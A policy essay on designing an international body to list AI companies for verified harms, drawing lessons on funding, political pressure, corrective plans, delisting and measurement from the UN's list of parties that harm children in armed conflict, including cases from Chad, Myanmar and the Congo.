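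Compulsory funding is still worth having, provided that the reporting body does not depend too heavily on any one government. Suppose an AI reporting body costs $40 million a year, no government pays more than 10%, and the body keeps a reserve equal to one year's budget. If the two largest payers stopped paying, it would lose $8 million a year and could cover the gap for five years. With two payers at 40% each, the same reserve would last only 15 months. The cap has a political drawback, because governments that pay little may get as much say as those with most of the expertise, and the largest countries might not join on those terms.

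An independent panel should make the final decision, so that no single official has to choose between a listing and some other duty. Different groups of countries might nominate its seven members, who would each serve a single six-year term. Members should not hold shares in AI companies or join one soon after leaving. These restrictions would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The panel could hire technical staff with recent industry experience, but keep them away from cases involving a former employer.

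**A record of overrides** would still be necessary if the body's director or member governments could reverse the panel. It would show the panel's recommendation, the final decision, who made the change and why. With such a record in 2015, Ban would have had to explain his decision, and a good explanation would have protected him from the suspicion that he had given in to pressure. Officials could still privately influence the panel's staff before they wrote anything down. The body should also publish a log of its meetings and calls with parties under review, though this would miss informal conversations.

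**Private review** is the hardest source of pressure to remove, because some private review is fair. Mouallimi reasonably complained that Saudi Arabia had no chance to challenge the figures before the UN published them. In 2017 the UN overcorrected by giving one government months to argue. The 21 days proposed earlier for AI cases would be long enough to correct a mistake, and the publication date should not move if the party asks for more time. If new evidence arrives on the last day, the body could publish what it has already verified, mark the disputed part as under review, and set a date for settling it. Some entries would later need correcting, but that is a smaller risk than letting any party delay its own entry indefinitely.

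### A few companies and two governments

Dozens of countries and charities can tell the UN what happened in a war, but far fewer organisations have the evidence about AI harms and the people who can interpret it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers make the best open-weight ones. A reporting body that lost the cooperation of three or four of these companies and the US and Chinese governments would struggle to investigate many of the most serious incidents.

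Companies would rarely need to threaten an evaluator explicitly, because an evaluator that depends on voluntary access knows that an unwelcome finding could end that access. Even after Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, the company still controlled much of the evidence that readers could see. A company can also make a reporting body dependent on it through gifts, such as free computing power that the body would find hard to replace.

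The best protection is a legal right to the evidence, so that access no longer depends on companies' goodwill. Until governments grant that right, the body should collect as much as it can from hospitals, customers and telephone networks, just as UN monitors turn to other sources when an army refuses to talk. It should pay for its own computing and publish the terms on which each company gave it access, including what the company removed from a draft. Some companies would respond by offering less, but readers would know what restrictions each company had imposed.

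The Chinese and US governments can each prevent a willing company from cooperating. Chinese authorities could use their inspection powers after an incident and tell no one abroad. In the United States, events in 2026 showed how much informal power the government has over the leading developers.

### How Washington can put pressure on AI companies

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could access the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing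 System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

The use of export controls suggests that the official justification is keeping sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. A government may have good reason to act quickly if it thinks a model could help an adversary. Security could also justify some secrecy about testing, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. It is harder to see why the rules themselves should be secret. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without the rules, an outsider cannot tell whether officials treat a company they dislike the same as one they favour.

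This concern has already arisen in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, because the armed forces might come to depend on them. A federal appeals court accepted the security argument by two votes to one in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The two designations were made under different laws, but the rulings show how hard it can be to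 separate a real security concern from punishment.

A company in this position might hesitate to give an international body its logs, even if nobody had told it not to, because officials might object and act against its next model. The government could also forbid the disclosure by classifying the evidence or treating it as a controlled export.

Most of the UN disputes concern governments that wanted to stay off the list, but Ukraine and the Palestinians have pushed hard to get their opponents onto it. Similarly, a government in a dispute with an AI company might welcome an international finding against the company, and supply damaging evidence about it while staying silent about its rivals. American officials could do this to a Chinese developer, or Chinese officials to an American one. The reporting body should therefore log requests to list a party as carefully as requests to leave one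 off, and look for independent evidence before relying on what a government submits about a company it is in dispute with.

Governments that join should promise not to punish companies for giving the body evidence. If a government blocks evidence on security grounds, the public entry should name that government and describe in general terms what is missing, so that readers do not blame the company for the gap. A government could avoid being named by keeping its order secret. The body might then know only that a previously cooperative company had stopped replying, and it should publish that fact with the date.

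## Agreeing corrective plans and removing names

A listed party needs a way off the list that does not depend on how much pressure it can apply. The UN mechanism uses action plans for this, but a plan is only useful if the UN can check its steps and waits for the party to complete them before removing its name.

### What an action plan contains

The United Nations field manual asks country task forces to negotiate plans that are "concrete, time-bound and verifiable". Each plan covers the violations for which the UN listed the party. For a government army that recruits children, the United Nations web page on action plans gives these typical steps:

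- The army orders its troops to stop recruiting children, and the state makes recruitment a crime.
- The army releases every child in its ranks, and the children get help returning to civilian life.
- Recruiters check ages, which may first require better birth registration.
- Inspectors can visit camps and bases regularly and without obstruction.
- The authorities investigate and prosecute people who recruit children.

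Plans for other violations contain different steps. According to Watchlist's *Action Plans*, a guide for charities, a plan on killing and maiming can require an army to revise its rules on the use of force, clear mines and return the remains of dead children to their families. A plan may also call for a public apology. The steps are compulsory, but the party can negotiate how to carry them out. Armed groups do not have to pass laws, because only states can.

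Every plan has deadlines, but they have often had little effect. Watchlist's *Action plans to prevent and end violations against children* (2013), which drew on 49 interviews and a review of plans in six countries, found no case in which a party faced direct consequences for failing to comply. It recommended that plans include such consequences, along with budgets and measurable results, and that the parties publicise their commitments so that local people could help monitor them. The full text of a plan normally stays confidential unless the signatories decide to publish it, partly because it may contain military details.

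### Two conditions for removal

A party can leave the list when it meets both of these conditions, which Watchlist takes from the Secretary-General's 2010 report:

1. It has stopped the violations for which the UN listed it, and the UN can confirm this.
2. It has signed an action plan on those violations and fully carried it out.

A party can be removed from the list only if its violations ended during the previous annual reporting cycle, according to the United Nations' *Accountability* page. The country task force checks each step of the plan and makes a recommendation. The Special Representative then determines whether the plan is complete, and the Secretary-General decides whether to remove the name. Monitoring continues after a removal, and the UN can put the party back on the list. The mechanism closes in a country only when every party there has been off the list for one annual cycle.

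Both conditions are necessary because an army could complete every task in its plan and still recruit children, or stop recruiting during a ceasefire without making changes that would prevent it from starting again.

Some parties cannot sign a plan even if they want to. Myanmar's government would not let the UN sign one with the Karenni Army, a rebel group, because the group had not joined the national ceasefire. The United Nations' *Termination of the MRM* page tells local officials to ask headquarters what to do when a party has stopped its violations but cannot sign a plan. An AI reporting body would need a similar exception for a company whose government forbids it to sign.

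The UN system has a conflict of interest because the same task force negotiates the plan, raises money for it, monitors it and recommends whether to call it complete. Officials who have spent years on an agreement will want it to succeed. An AI body should have one team negotiate the plan and another check it.

### Chad completed its plan

Chad's army signed a plan on child recruitment in June 2011, after a two-year process in which UN officials were at times in daily contact with the government. American diplomats also pressed for the plan, and could point to a US law that restricts military aid to governments that use child soldiers.

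Progress was slow at first. The UN peacekeeping mission that had supported the talks withdrew, leaving fewer staff and less money for the work. The plan named the organisations responsible for carrying it out but did not explain how they would pay for it. In April 2013, Watchlist attributed the delay to this lack of resources and to weak commitment from the government.

The UN removed Chad's army from the list in 2014. By then Chad had completed all the reforms and measures in its plan, according to *A Year of Progress for “Children, Not Soldiers”*, an opinion article by a UN official published by Inter Press Service. The army was not on the 2026 list.

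The same article warned that completing such steps does not guarantee children's safety if fighting resumes. It gave the example of South Sudan, where measures such as child protection units in the army were not enough when war returned. This is a good reason to continue monitoring after a name is removed.

### The Philippines took eight years

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the Philippines, signed its plan in August 2009, six years after the UN first listed it. According to the political science paper *When do rebels sign agreements with the United Nations*, the group agreed to check ages, release children, help them return to society and change its internal code of conduct.

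The deadline passed without consequence, and the group was unsure whether it still had to follow the original agreement. The plan also fitted the situation badly because it provided for a conventional demobilisation, as if the children lived in barracks under military command, when they lived in their own communities. Child protection workers told Watchlist that working with those communities would have been more effective.

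Early progress in registering children was a poor guide to when they would leave the group. By the time of the UN's tenth annual report, registration had advanced in 18 of the group's 21 base commands, according to CRIN's *Secretary-General's 10th Annual Report on Children and Armed Conflict*. Yet in 2016 about 2,000 children were still informally associated with the group, which had roughly 15,000 members. In 2017 the group released 1,859 children and the UN removed it from the list.

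The figure of 2,000 was an estimate and some of the children may have turned 18, so the gap of about 140 does not prove that the group kept children back. The UN removed the group's name after a large number of children had been released and could be counted, rather than on a promise to release them later.

### Myanmar left the list too early

Myanmar's army signed a corrective plan in June 2012. In its June 2020 annual report, the UN stopped listing the army for recruiting and using children, but kept it on the list for killing and maiming and for sexual violence. In the same report, the UN recorded that the army had recruited eight boys in 2019 and used 197 children for work such as carrying bricks and harvesting rice. Another 125 recruits whom the UN and the army believed to be children were still waiting for age checks.

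The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict in Myanmar* (2020) gave six reasons for the removal. The table compares them with the evidence in the two UN reports.

| Reason for removal | What the UN could check | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The army was still carrying out its plan | Individual steps, such as the release of 59 boys and young men | Completion of the plan |
| The government had created a task force to end recruitment | Its existence | Proof that it had ended recruitment |
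| A new law made all six grave violations crimes | The text of the law | Proof that the authorities enforced it |
| Recruitment had fallen significantly | The number of new recruits found | An end to recruitment, and any fall in the use of children |
| The army was disciplining offenders | 18 reported cases in 2019 | Any reported case in 2020 |
| The army had agreed to keep tracing and releasing children from earlier years | The agreement | The remaining releases |

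The army had met neither condition for removal. In a statement published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2020), a group of non-governmental organisations objected that removing it broke the 2010 criteria. The UN also removed the Saudi-led coalition that year, on similar grounds.

The choice of measure made Myanmar's record look better than it was. The UN treats recruitment and use as one violation, but its reasons for removing the army from the list mentioned only the fall in recruitment. Of the 205 new cases in 2019, 96% involved the use of children. Use was also growing, with 301 boys used in the first half of 2020 alone. On 1 January 2020, for example, the army made 15 boys and 15 adults from one village clear bushes at a military compound without pay.

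Clearing bushes for a day is far less harmful than being sent to fight, and the fall in recruitment was real progress. The UN could have acknowledged both without removing the name. Even short periods of work put the boys at risk, because an enemy might treat them as part of the army.

The army also controlled one of the checks on its own behaviour. The country task force had used age documents to establish that six suspected recruits were under 18, but the army had not released them because it had not finished its own age verification. In other cases, the army had falsified age documents or confiscated children's identity cards.

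After the military coup of February 2021, the UN again listed Myanmar's army for recruiting children. Inter Press Service's *The Importance of Being Listed* (2021), an opinion article, attributed this more to the changed politics than to a surge in recruitment. It drew on Amnesty International's interviews with more than 110 experts, including people who report violations to the UN. Several people in Myanmar said they had felt defeated when the army was removed from the list and wondered why they had bothered to document the abuses. A humanitarian worker in Iraq described a group resigning over the politics of the process.

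A premature removal can therefore drive away the people most likely to notice the mistake. Premature removals are still a problem. Pax Christi's *Open Letter to SG Guterres* (2026) complained that parties had come off the list without ending their violations.

### What an AI corrective plan should require

The UN cases suggest six requirements for a company or public agency that wants to leave an AI list:

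1. It finds the cause of the harm and of its own failure to respond.
2. An outside laboratory tests the fix.
3. The people harmed receive compensation.
4. Inspectors can question staff and read the relevant records.
5. The product runs for a set period without the harm recurring.
6. The party returns to the list if the harm comes back.

The first requirement has two parts because an honest accident alone does not put anyone on the list under the rule proposed earlier. If a company repaired its software but still ignored complaints, the reason for listing it would remain.

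The company should pay for the outside test, but the reporting body should choose the laboratory. The laboratory should keep some of its test cases secret, or the company could adjust the product to pass those cases without fixing the wider fault. No step needed for removal should depend on the company's own verdict, the way the release of the six recruits in Myanmar depended on the army's.

Compensation is harder to settle. Companies will usually want a family to give up its right to sue in return for the money. The plan could allow this if the family has had independent legal advice, but it should not allow the company to buy the family's silence. Inspectors should also be able to interview employees without a manager present.

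The trial period should depend on how much people use the product as well as how much time passes, because a company that withdraws its product for six months will have a clean record without having proved anything. If a product handles 6,000 cases a month and causes no harm for six months, it has a clean record over 36,000 cases. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides three by the number of cases to give the highest rate of harm that would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none. Here that rate is 3 ÷ 36,000, or one in 12,000. If customers had used the product for only one of those months, the limit would be one in 2,000. The method assumes that the cases are independent and that somebody would notice every harm.

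Chad's experience suggests that the plan should also name who pays for each step. A large developer can pay for its own steps, but a public hospital in a poor country might need help from a small fund. The reporting body should publish the plan with trade secrets removed. If a party misses a deadline, the body should announce the missed deadline within a week and postpone the earliest date for removing the party's name by the length of the delay.

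### Does a new model inherit the listing?

A developer may replace a faulty model before completing the corrective plan. The UN has faced a similar problem with armed groups that change their names, merge or split.

The Sudan People's Liberation Army signed an action plan as a rebel group in 2009 but did not carry it out. After South Sudan became independent in 2011, the group became the national army and signed a new plan in 2012. It later became the South Sudan People's Defence Forces, which signed another plan in 2020. The UN still listed the force for recruitment in 2026, despite its change in status and name.

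The UN also keeps track of armed groups after they split. In 2020 it listed the "former Séléka coalition and associated groups" in the Central African Republic as a single entry, according to Watchlist's *Recommendations to the Security Council* (2020). Watchlist's *Monthly Update* (2025) on the country shows that by 2025 three armed groups that had emerged from the coalition each had their own entry. In Colombia, the 2025 list included dissident groups from the FARC-EP, a rebel army that had made peace in 2016. Watchlist's *Monthly Update* (2025) on Colombia also gives two names for another listed group, the Clan del Golfo, which makes it harder for the group to avoid notice by using its other name.

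Under the rules proposed for AI, the developer's name stays on the list whatever it does with the model. The entry also contains a warning about the faulty version, and a new version should inherit that warning if either of these is true:

- The developer built it from the faulty version, or reused the part that failed.
- It does the same job for the same customers.

The warning would end only when the new version passed the outside test, because customers cannot easily tell whether the fault is gone. This may seem unfair to a developer that has built a better model from scratch, but a good model should pass quickly.

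An update should restart the trial period unless it passes the outside test and leaves the repaired part unchanged. Restarting the period after every update might lead developers to put off urgent security fixes, but never restarting it could let a developer earn a clean record with one model and then sell another.

A developer might also retire the product. The UN removes parties from its list when they cease to exist, but a developer that retires one product still exists. The reporting body could close the product warning once no customer uses the product, but the developer would still have to pay compensation and show that it now handles complaints properly.

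### A plan for the late ambulances

In the invented ambulance case, the developer is on the list because it did not warn its customers after an ambulance service in country D reported the fault. The developer signs the following plan on 1 March 2028. The plan covers the faulty version and anything that replaces it. The developer's name can come off the list on 31 January 2029 at the earliest.

| Deadline | What the developer must do | Evidence |
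|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2028 | Move every customer off the faulty version | Confirmation from each customer |
| 15 April | Explain the fault and why nobody passed on D's complaint | Code history, support records and private staff interviews |
| 1 June | Pass the outside test | No free ambulance marked busy for over a minute in 900 replays of the 18 verified calls and 10,000 new simulated calls |
| 30 June | Offer compensation in all 18 verified cases | Confirmation from patients or families, with amounts set by an independent assessor |
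| 1 July to 31 December | Run the agent on at least 36,000 live calls without the fault causing harm | Ambulance positions and telephone records, sent directly by the ambulance services |
| 31 December | Escalate three test complaints within 24 hours each | Unannounced complaints that inspectors send through a cooperating ambulance service |

In June, before the trial period starts, the agent only suggests which ambulances to send, and human dispatchers make the decisions. This lets inspectors compare its suggestions with real events without putting patients at risk.

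If the agent handled 6,000 calls in the month of the original delays, the 18 verified cases are about one in 330 calls, far above the limit of one in 12,000 that a clean trial would establish. Inspectors would also count every free ambulance that the agent marked as busy, even if no patient was harmed, because these errors would reveal the fault before anyone died.

The plan does not require compensation for the five alleged deaths. If investigators later verify any of them, the developer must offer those families compensation too. The dispatch company is not part of this plan and would need its own if the reporting body listed it.

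### How a premature removal would come to light

Suppose the reporting body removes the developer from its list on 1 September 2028, five months early. The developer has passed the outside test, offered compensation and set up a safety committee. The agent's fault has caused one verified harmful delay since July, compared with 18 in the original month, and the body announces a "significant decrease".

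Anyone who compares the announcement with the published plan can see the mistake the same day. The harm has not stopped, four months of the trial remain, and the developer has handled only one of the three test complaints. The plan never required a safety committee, and having one does not show that the developer now warns its customers.

In October the developer replaces the agent with a new model under a different name and skips the outside test. The ambulance services are still sending their records, because monitoring continues for a year after any removal. The records for the week of 16 October show that the new model marked 14 free ambulances as busy. A dispatcher in country C reports the same problem through the confidential channel.

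The body alerts every customer at once. It then sends the developer a draft entry with the usual 21 days to reply, so the name could be back on the list by mid-November. It does not need to show that the developer ignored a second warning, because the first one also applies to the new model. By contrast, Myanmar's army was not relisted for recruitment until the next annual report.

The body should also review any other removals that relied on the same reasoning.

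## Judging whether named parties change their behaviour

The UN has negotiated plans with dozens of armed forces and groups, yet in 2025 it verified harm to more children than in any earlier year. Neither fact shows whether the list works. An AI reporting body would have the same trouble judging whether naming a company had made its products safer.

### Promises, releases and violations

By one United Nations count, government forces have signed 11 action plans and armed groups 27. Twelve parties complied fully and left the list. A December 2025 United Nations report counts over 40 plans. It also states that armed forces and groups have released more than 220,000 children since the General Assembly created the mandate in 1996.

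Twelve out of 38 would be a success rate of about a third, but some parties signed more than one plan. Blume and Holmes count 31 signatories in *The UN Children and Armed Conflict agenda as an accountability mechanism*, which raises the rate to 39%. That figure understates the UN's success in one way, because some signatories ceased to exist before they could finish, and overstates it in another, because it leaves out parties that never signed. In *Implementing the ‘Children and Armed Conflict’ Agenda*, a study for Watchlist, Grace (2024) reports that only 21 of the 72 parties on the 2024 list had a plan in progress.

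Five of the parties that the UN credits with complying fought in Côte d'Ivoire and signed in 2005 or 2006, so the end of one civil war accounts for much of the record of compliance.

Every release benefits a child, but a group can release children and recruit others in the same year. In 2025 the Taliban released 185 boys, and the UN verified that it had recruited or used 204. A running total of releases also never falls, regardless of how many children remain in the group.

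Verified violations fell by about 7%, from 41,370 in 2024 to 38,558 in 2025. The number of children affected reached a record 24,174, which Watchlist notes was 7.5% more than the year before, even though the UN's report covered three fewer conflicts. News reports often wrongly call the number of violations a record, and an Associated Press story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star said it had risen for a fourth year in a row.

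The total number of violations could fall while more children were killed or maimed because it counts a blocked aid convoy and a child's death as one violation each. In the year the total fell, verified killings rose by 34% and maimings by 10%.

UN News (2026) reports that 2025 was the first year in which government forces committed most of the violations. Almost a third of the violations took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, where the UN attributed most of them to Israeli forces. This one war had a large effect on the global balance, so the change doesn't mean that armed groups had reformed.

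The amount of fighting affects the totals in other years too. Grace compared violations with combatant deaths between 2009 and 2023 and found that the two often rose and fell together. The exception was 2015 to 2017, when combatant deaths fell and violations kept rising. A list could therefore restrain some armies while new wars raise the total, but nobody knows how many children those armies would have harmed without it.

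### How less harm can produce a higher count

The UN can count only the cases that somebody reports and a monitor then verifies:

verified cases = true cases × share reported × share of reports verified

Suppose a reporting body for AI opens a hotline and hires more investigators, while companies make their products safer.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 1,000 | 800 |
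| Share that somebody reports | 40% | 50% |
| Share of reports that investigators verify | 25% | 40% |
| Share of all harms verified | 10% | 20% |
| Verified harms | 100 | 160 |

Harm has fallen by 20%, but the count has risen by 60%. A journalist who saw only the last row would conclude that the system had failed.

The number of verified harms can also fall while actual harms rise. If actual harms rose from 1,000 to 1,200 while the share verified fell from 10% to 5%, the verified count would drop from 100 to 60. A government could cause such a drop by cutting the investigators' budget, then present it as evidence that AI had become safer.

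A simple check is to calculate how much the verified share of violations would have to change to explain the whole movement in the count. The UN's count fell 7% in 2025, and a small change would explain that. If monitors had verified 10% of all violations in 2024 and 9.3% in 2025, the count would have fallen 7% with no change in the harm. The United Nations lost verification capacity that year, which could easily account for the fall.

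Late verification makes the yearly figures even less clear. Of the 32,990 violations in the UN's 2024 report, which covered 2023, 2,285 had happened in earlier years.

### The parties that sign may be the ones ready to change

The best statistical study of action plans explains who signs them, not whether they work. In *When do rebels sign agreements with the United Nations*, Jo and Yi (2023) examined armed groups in civil wars from 2000 to 2015. Of the 120 groups they found had used child soldiers, only ten, from five countries, had signed a plan.

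The two political scientists recorded whether each group signed in each year and what its circumstances were. Groups were more likely to sign if they held territory, had made a peace agreement, or were fighting an insecure government. Holding territory added about 10 percentage points to the estimated chance of signing, and a peace agreement about 7. The explanation is that a group with a settled population to govern cares more about its reputation, and an insecure government has more reason to let the UN talk to its enemies.

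These estimates are fragile because the model uses 14 factors to explain nine signings. One or two different decisions by armed groups could have changed the results. The general pattern is more believable than the percentages because it fits how the negotiations work. The UN usually needs the government's consent before it can approach a rebel group.

The pattern also makes a simple comparison between signers and non-signers misleading. A group that has just made peace needs fewer fighters of any age. If it signs a plan and then releases the children in its ranks, the plan may have helped organise a release that would have happened anyway. That help is still useful, because the children need somewhere to go and somebody has to check that they have left, but it is a much smaller achievement than persuading a group at war to give up part of its army.

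Selection also affects which groups are listed. *Blacklisted Rebels (2019)*, a doctoral dissertation, followed the armed groups that the UN listed between 2002 and 2018 through four stages: committing violations, being listed, signing a plan and complying with it. It argues that the UN's decision to list a group depends strongly on whether the host government wants it listed. If so, any difference between listed and unlisted groups may partly reflect how hard host governments lobbied for listing.

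An AI list would have the same weakness. A company might sign a corrective plan because a new chief executive had already decided to fix the product, and the list would get credit for that decision.

Chance can create a similar illusion. Take the earlier example of a company that averages eight serious harms a year, and suppose it faces a review whenever it reaches 10 in a year. The years in which it reaches 10 will average about 11.5 harms, because they are the years when chance pushed the count well above average. The years that follow will average eight again, so harm will appear to fall by 30% after a review even if the company ignores the body's letters.

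### Two warnings about pressure

Public criticism without a negotiated way out has a poor record. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined whether governments in 145 countries behaved better after Amnesty International, two news magazines or the UN Commission on Human Rights publicly criticised them between 1975 and 2000. It used one scale for political terror, defined as killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and another for political rights such as fair elections.

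Governments did not generally reduce terror after the criticism, and torture and disappearances rose slightly, but some governments improved political rights. Hafner-Burton suggests that a leader can pass an election law more easily than control every police station, and that some leaders hold elections to please foreign critics while having opponents beaten to make sure they win.

The evidence that criticism made matters worse is not strong. The increase in torture was small, about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2 for each additional source of criticism. Critics may also have been responding to governments that were already becoming more violent. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this, but warns that the correction was unreliable for terror. In her main results, the improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from no change.

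Her data end before the UN began its list, and parties named in a magazine article are not asked to negotiate an action plan. Her findings are therefore better evidence about naming alone than about the UN's combination of naming and negotiation. But they suggest that a named party will improve whatever is easiest to display. For example, a company could publish a new safety policy and appoint a committee while its support staff kept ignoring complaints.

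Cutting off resources may make child recruitment more likely. *A Call to Arms* compares 187 rebel groups active between 1989 and 2011 and finds that groups were more likely to recruit children if the country they fought in was under sanctions, with the predicted chance rising from 88.0% to 95.4%. The proposed explanation is that sanctions leave families poorer and make adult fighters and weapons harder to afford, so children become easier to recruit and more useful. A group that is already isolated internationally also has less reputation to protect.

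This study cannot establish that sanctions caused child recruitment. It records sanctions on the country rather than on the armed group, and does not follow each group before and after sanctions began. Countries under sanctions tend to have worse wars, which could explain both the sanctions and the recruitment. The study tries to match similar conflicts, but it can do so only on measured factors. When it separates the types of sanction, only arms and military sanctions have a clear association with child recruitment, and that association weakens in the matched sample.

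The risk that a listing prolongs harm is still plausible enough to matter for AI. If a listing drove away most of a developer's customers, the developer might lay off the engineers who fix faults while hospitals that could not switch quickly were still using the product. Penalties should therefore apply to new sales and leave the developer free to repair products it has already sold.

### What moved the Congolese army

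The Democratic Republic of the Congo offers better evidence that pressure can work, because its army was slow to change and the timing is unusually clear. In 2009 the UN recorded 473 cases of the army recruiting children. The country made recruiting children a crime that year, but its courts were slow to convict anyone, and UN officials spent the next three years trying to get the government to sign a plan.

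At first, American presidents exempted the Congo each year from US restrictions on military aid to governments that use child soldiers. In 2012 the United States made some aid and training conditional on the plan. According to Grace, the Congolese government signed it several days later.

After the signing, the UN screened troops, the army introduced age checks for new recruits, and courts sentenced soldiers and police officers for recruiting children. The UN stopped listing the army for recruitment in 2017, after at least one full reporting period without a new case, but it verified one new case in 2025.

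The peacekeeping mission in the Congo had the largest child protection section of any in the world, which makes it less likely that the fall from 473 cases to one came from monitors losing access. The government may have been close to signing before the Americans acted, so the aid condition may not explain all of the improvement. The improvement was also narrow, as the army is still on the list for sexual violence and killed or maimed 100 children in 2025.

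The Congolese case and the wider studies point to several conditions for change, some with better support than others.

**A wish for legitimacy** is a motive with fairly consistent support. It fits the groups that signed after making peace, and *Blacklisted Rebels* concludes that groups consider their legitimacy both when they sign and when they comply.

**Central command** probably makes a group able to change its behaviour, but not likely to. A leader who controls the ranks can order fighters to recruit children as well as to release them. Jo and Yi (2019), in *Reforming Rebels*, expected groups that held territory to be better able to comply because their leaders could give orders and check on local commanders. But central command did not reliably predict signing in their later study, and in the matched sample of *A Call to Arms*, centrally commanded groups were more likely to recruit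 children.

**Money and weapons** matter when suppliers attach conditions to them, but suppliers often don't. Grace found that Russia provided 91% of the arms that Myanmar's military imported in 2023, when the UN attributed more than 1,900 violations to that military. Jo and Yi found that rebel groups were less likely to sign if a permanent member of the Security Council backed them, perhaps because they had less to gain from the UN.

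Access and outside scrutiny help the UN check whether promises are kept, but their effect on behaviour is harder to isolate. Grace reports fewer violations by governments in countries where citizens' groups are more active, but those countries may have less brutal governments to begin with. However, active citizens' groups should lead to more reporting, so the real difference may be larger than the reported one.

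Studies of the list as a whole have reached different conclusions. Blume and Holmes note that some find no convincing causal link between listing and better behaviour, while others find improvement among governments but not among armed groups. They are candid about this even though Blume co-chairs Watchlist.

### Who could put pressure on an AI company

An AI company is in some ways easier to influence than a militia. It needs customers and permission to operate, and its managers can change a product in an afternoon if it runs on the company's own servers. But they may lack a reason to do so. The possible sources of pressure below are inferred from the UN cases.

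| Source of pressure | What it could do after a listing | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Stop buying the product until the company completes its corrective plan | Switching may take months, and users of a free chatbot may never hear of the listing |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, or refuse to cover a fault that the company has not fixed | A very large developer can pay its own losses |
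| Public buyers | Sign no new contracts until the company agrees to a plan | The government may depend on the product, or favour the company |
| Investors | Make the next round of funding depend on the plan | They may profit more from rapid growth |
| Regulators | Inspect the company first, and treat a missed deadline as grounds for a formal investigation | The developer may be in another country |

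Public purchasing is the closest match to American aid to the Congo, because the buyer has something the company wants and can set a condition as simple as signing a published plan by a certain date. But governments can abuse this power. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, not after a verified harm. A purchasing rule should therefore apply to every listed company and automatically stop applying to a company when it leaves the list.

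Pressure will probably work best on companies that will soon need someone's approval, such as a start-up bidding for its first hospital contract or a developer preparing to go public. They resemble the armed groups that signed action plans after making peace. A developer with a rich and patient owner is more like a rebel group with a powerful foreign backer, and might ignore the list for years.

There is good evidence that publicity can change how companies behave. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers that had received large fines, generally those above a set amount. This let the economist Matthew Johnson compare employers just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so the comparison largely avoids the selection problem in the UN studies. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that after a press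 release, similar workplaces nearby broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

The result is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a listing could influence companies that are not on the list. But it may not transfer fully, because thousands of American employers face the same safety rules and can learn from a neighbour's fine, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. Those companies also receive so much press coverage that one more critical story might make little difference.

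The company cases described earlier are more mixed. OpenAI dropped its threat to a departing researcher's shares after press coverage, but some carmakers denied defects even to safety officials. OpenAI could reverse its policy cheaply, while a carmaker that admits a defect may have to recall thousands of vehicles. An AI company might likewise change a contract clause quickly but resist pressure for years over a fault in its main product.

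### Better ways to measure change

The number of verified harms attributed to a named company depends partly on how many people report them, so a reporting body should not judge the company by whether that number rises or falls. Several other measures depend less on the volume of reports.

The most direct method is to **test the company's response** with unannounced complaints, as in the ambulance developer's corrective plan. If inspectors sent 20 a year, and the company passed six to its engineers within a day in the first year and 17 in the second, its response would have improved, regardless of the number of public reports. Inspectors know how many complaints they sent, so they have no unknown share to estimate. The company might learn to recognise the tests, so inspectors would have to base them on real complaints and keep changing them.

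Another method is to **check a random sample** of the product's uses, including those that nobody complained about. This works badly for rare harms. Suppose a product causes 1,000 harms in a million uses one year and 800 in a million the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, investigators would have to check about 350,000 uses each year. Sampling works much better for the errors that come before a harm. If the rate of dangerous errors fell from 5% of uses to 4%, about 6,700 checks a year would be enough. The body would also need evidence that fewer errors lead to fewer injuries.

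Investigators can also compare two independent lists, such as reports from hospitals and reports from families, to estimate how many harms are on neither. They first verify the cases on each list. The more the lists overlap, the fewer cases both are likely to have missed. To estimate the true number of cases, investigators multiply the two lists' totals and divide by the number of cases that appear on both.

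| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from hospitals | 200 | 240 |
| Cases from families | 100 | 160 |
| Cases on both lists | 20 | 48 |
| Different cases known | 280 | 352 |
| Estimated true total | 200 × 100 ÷ 20 = 1,000 | 240 × 160 ÷ 48 = 800 |

The number of known cases rises by a quarter while the estimated harm falls by a fifth. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. But both hospitals and families are more likely to report a death than a mild injury, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. Estimating deaths and injuries separately would reduce this error.

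A cheaper option is to measure the trend from a fixed set of sources. The body could follow the same 50 hospitals every year, with the same questions and the same number of investigators. New channels would still find cases that deserve attention, but the body would leave those cases out of the trend. If a hospital dropped out, the body should recalculate the earlier years without it. It should also publish how many investigators it had and how often companies refused them records, so that readers could see when its capacity had changed.

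All of these measures should cover every kind of harm a company causes, not just the one that put it on the list. The Congolese army stopped recruiting children on a large scale but continued to kill them. Similarly, a company could take engineers off fraud prevention to fix its hospital software, and fraud might then increase.

Even if a company's behaviour improves after it is listed, the listing may not be the cause. Comparing listed companies with those that were only warned would help show whether it was, especially where the two groups had behaved almost equally badly. Publishing the reasons for every decision would make that comparison possible. But an AI list might include only a handful of large developers, too few for reliable statistics.

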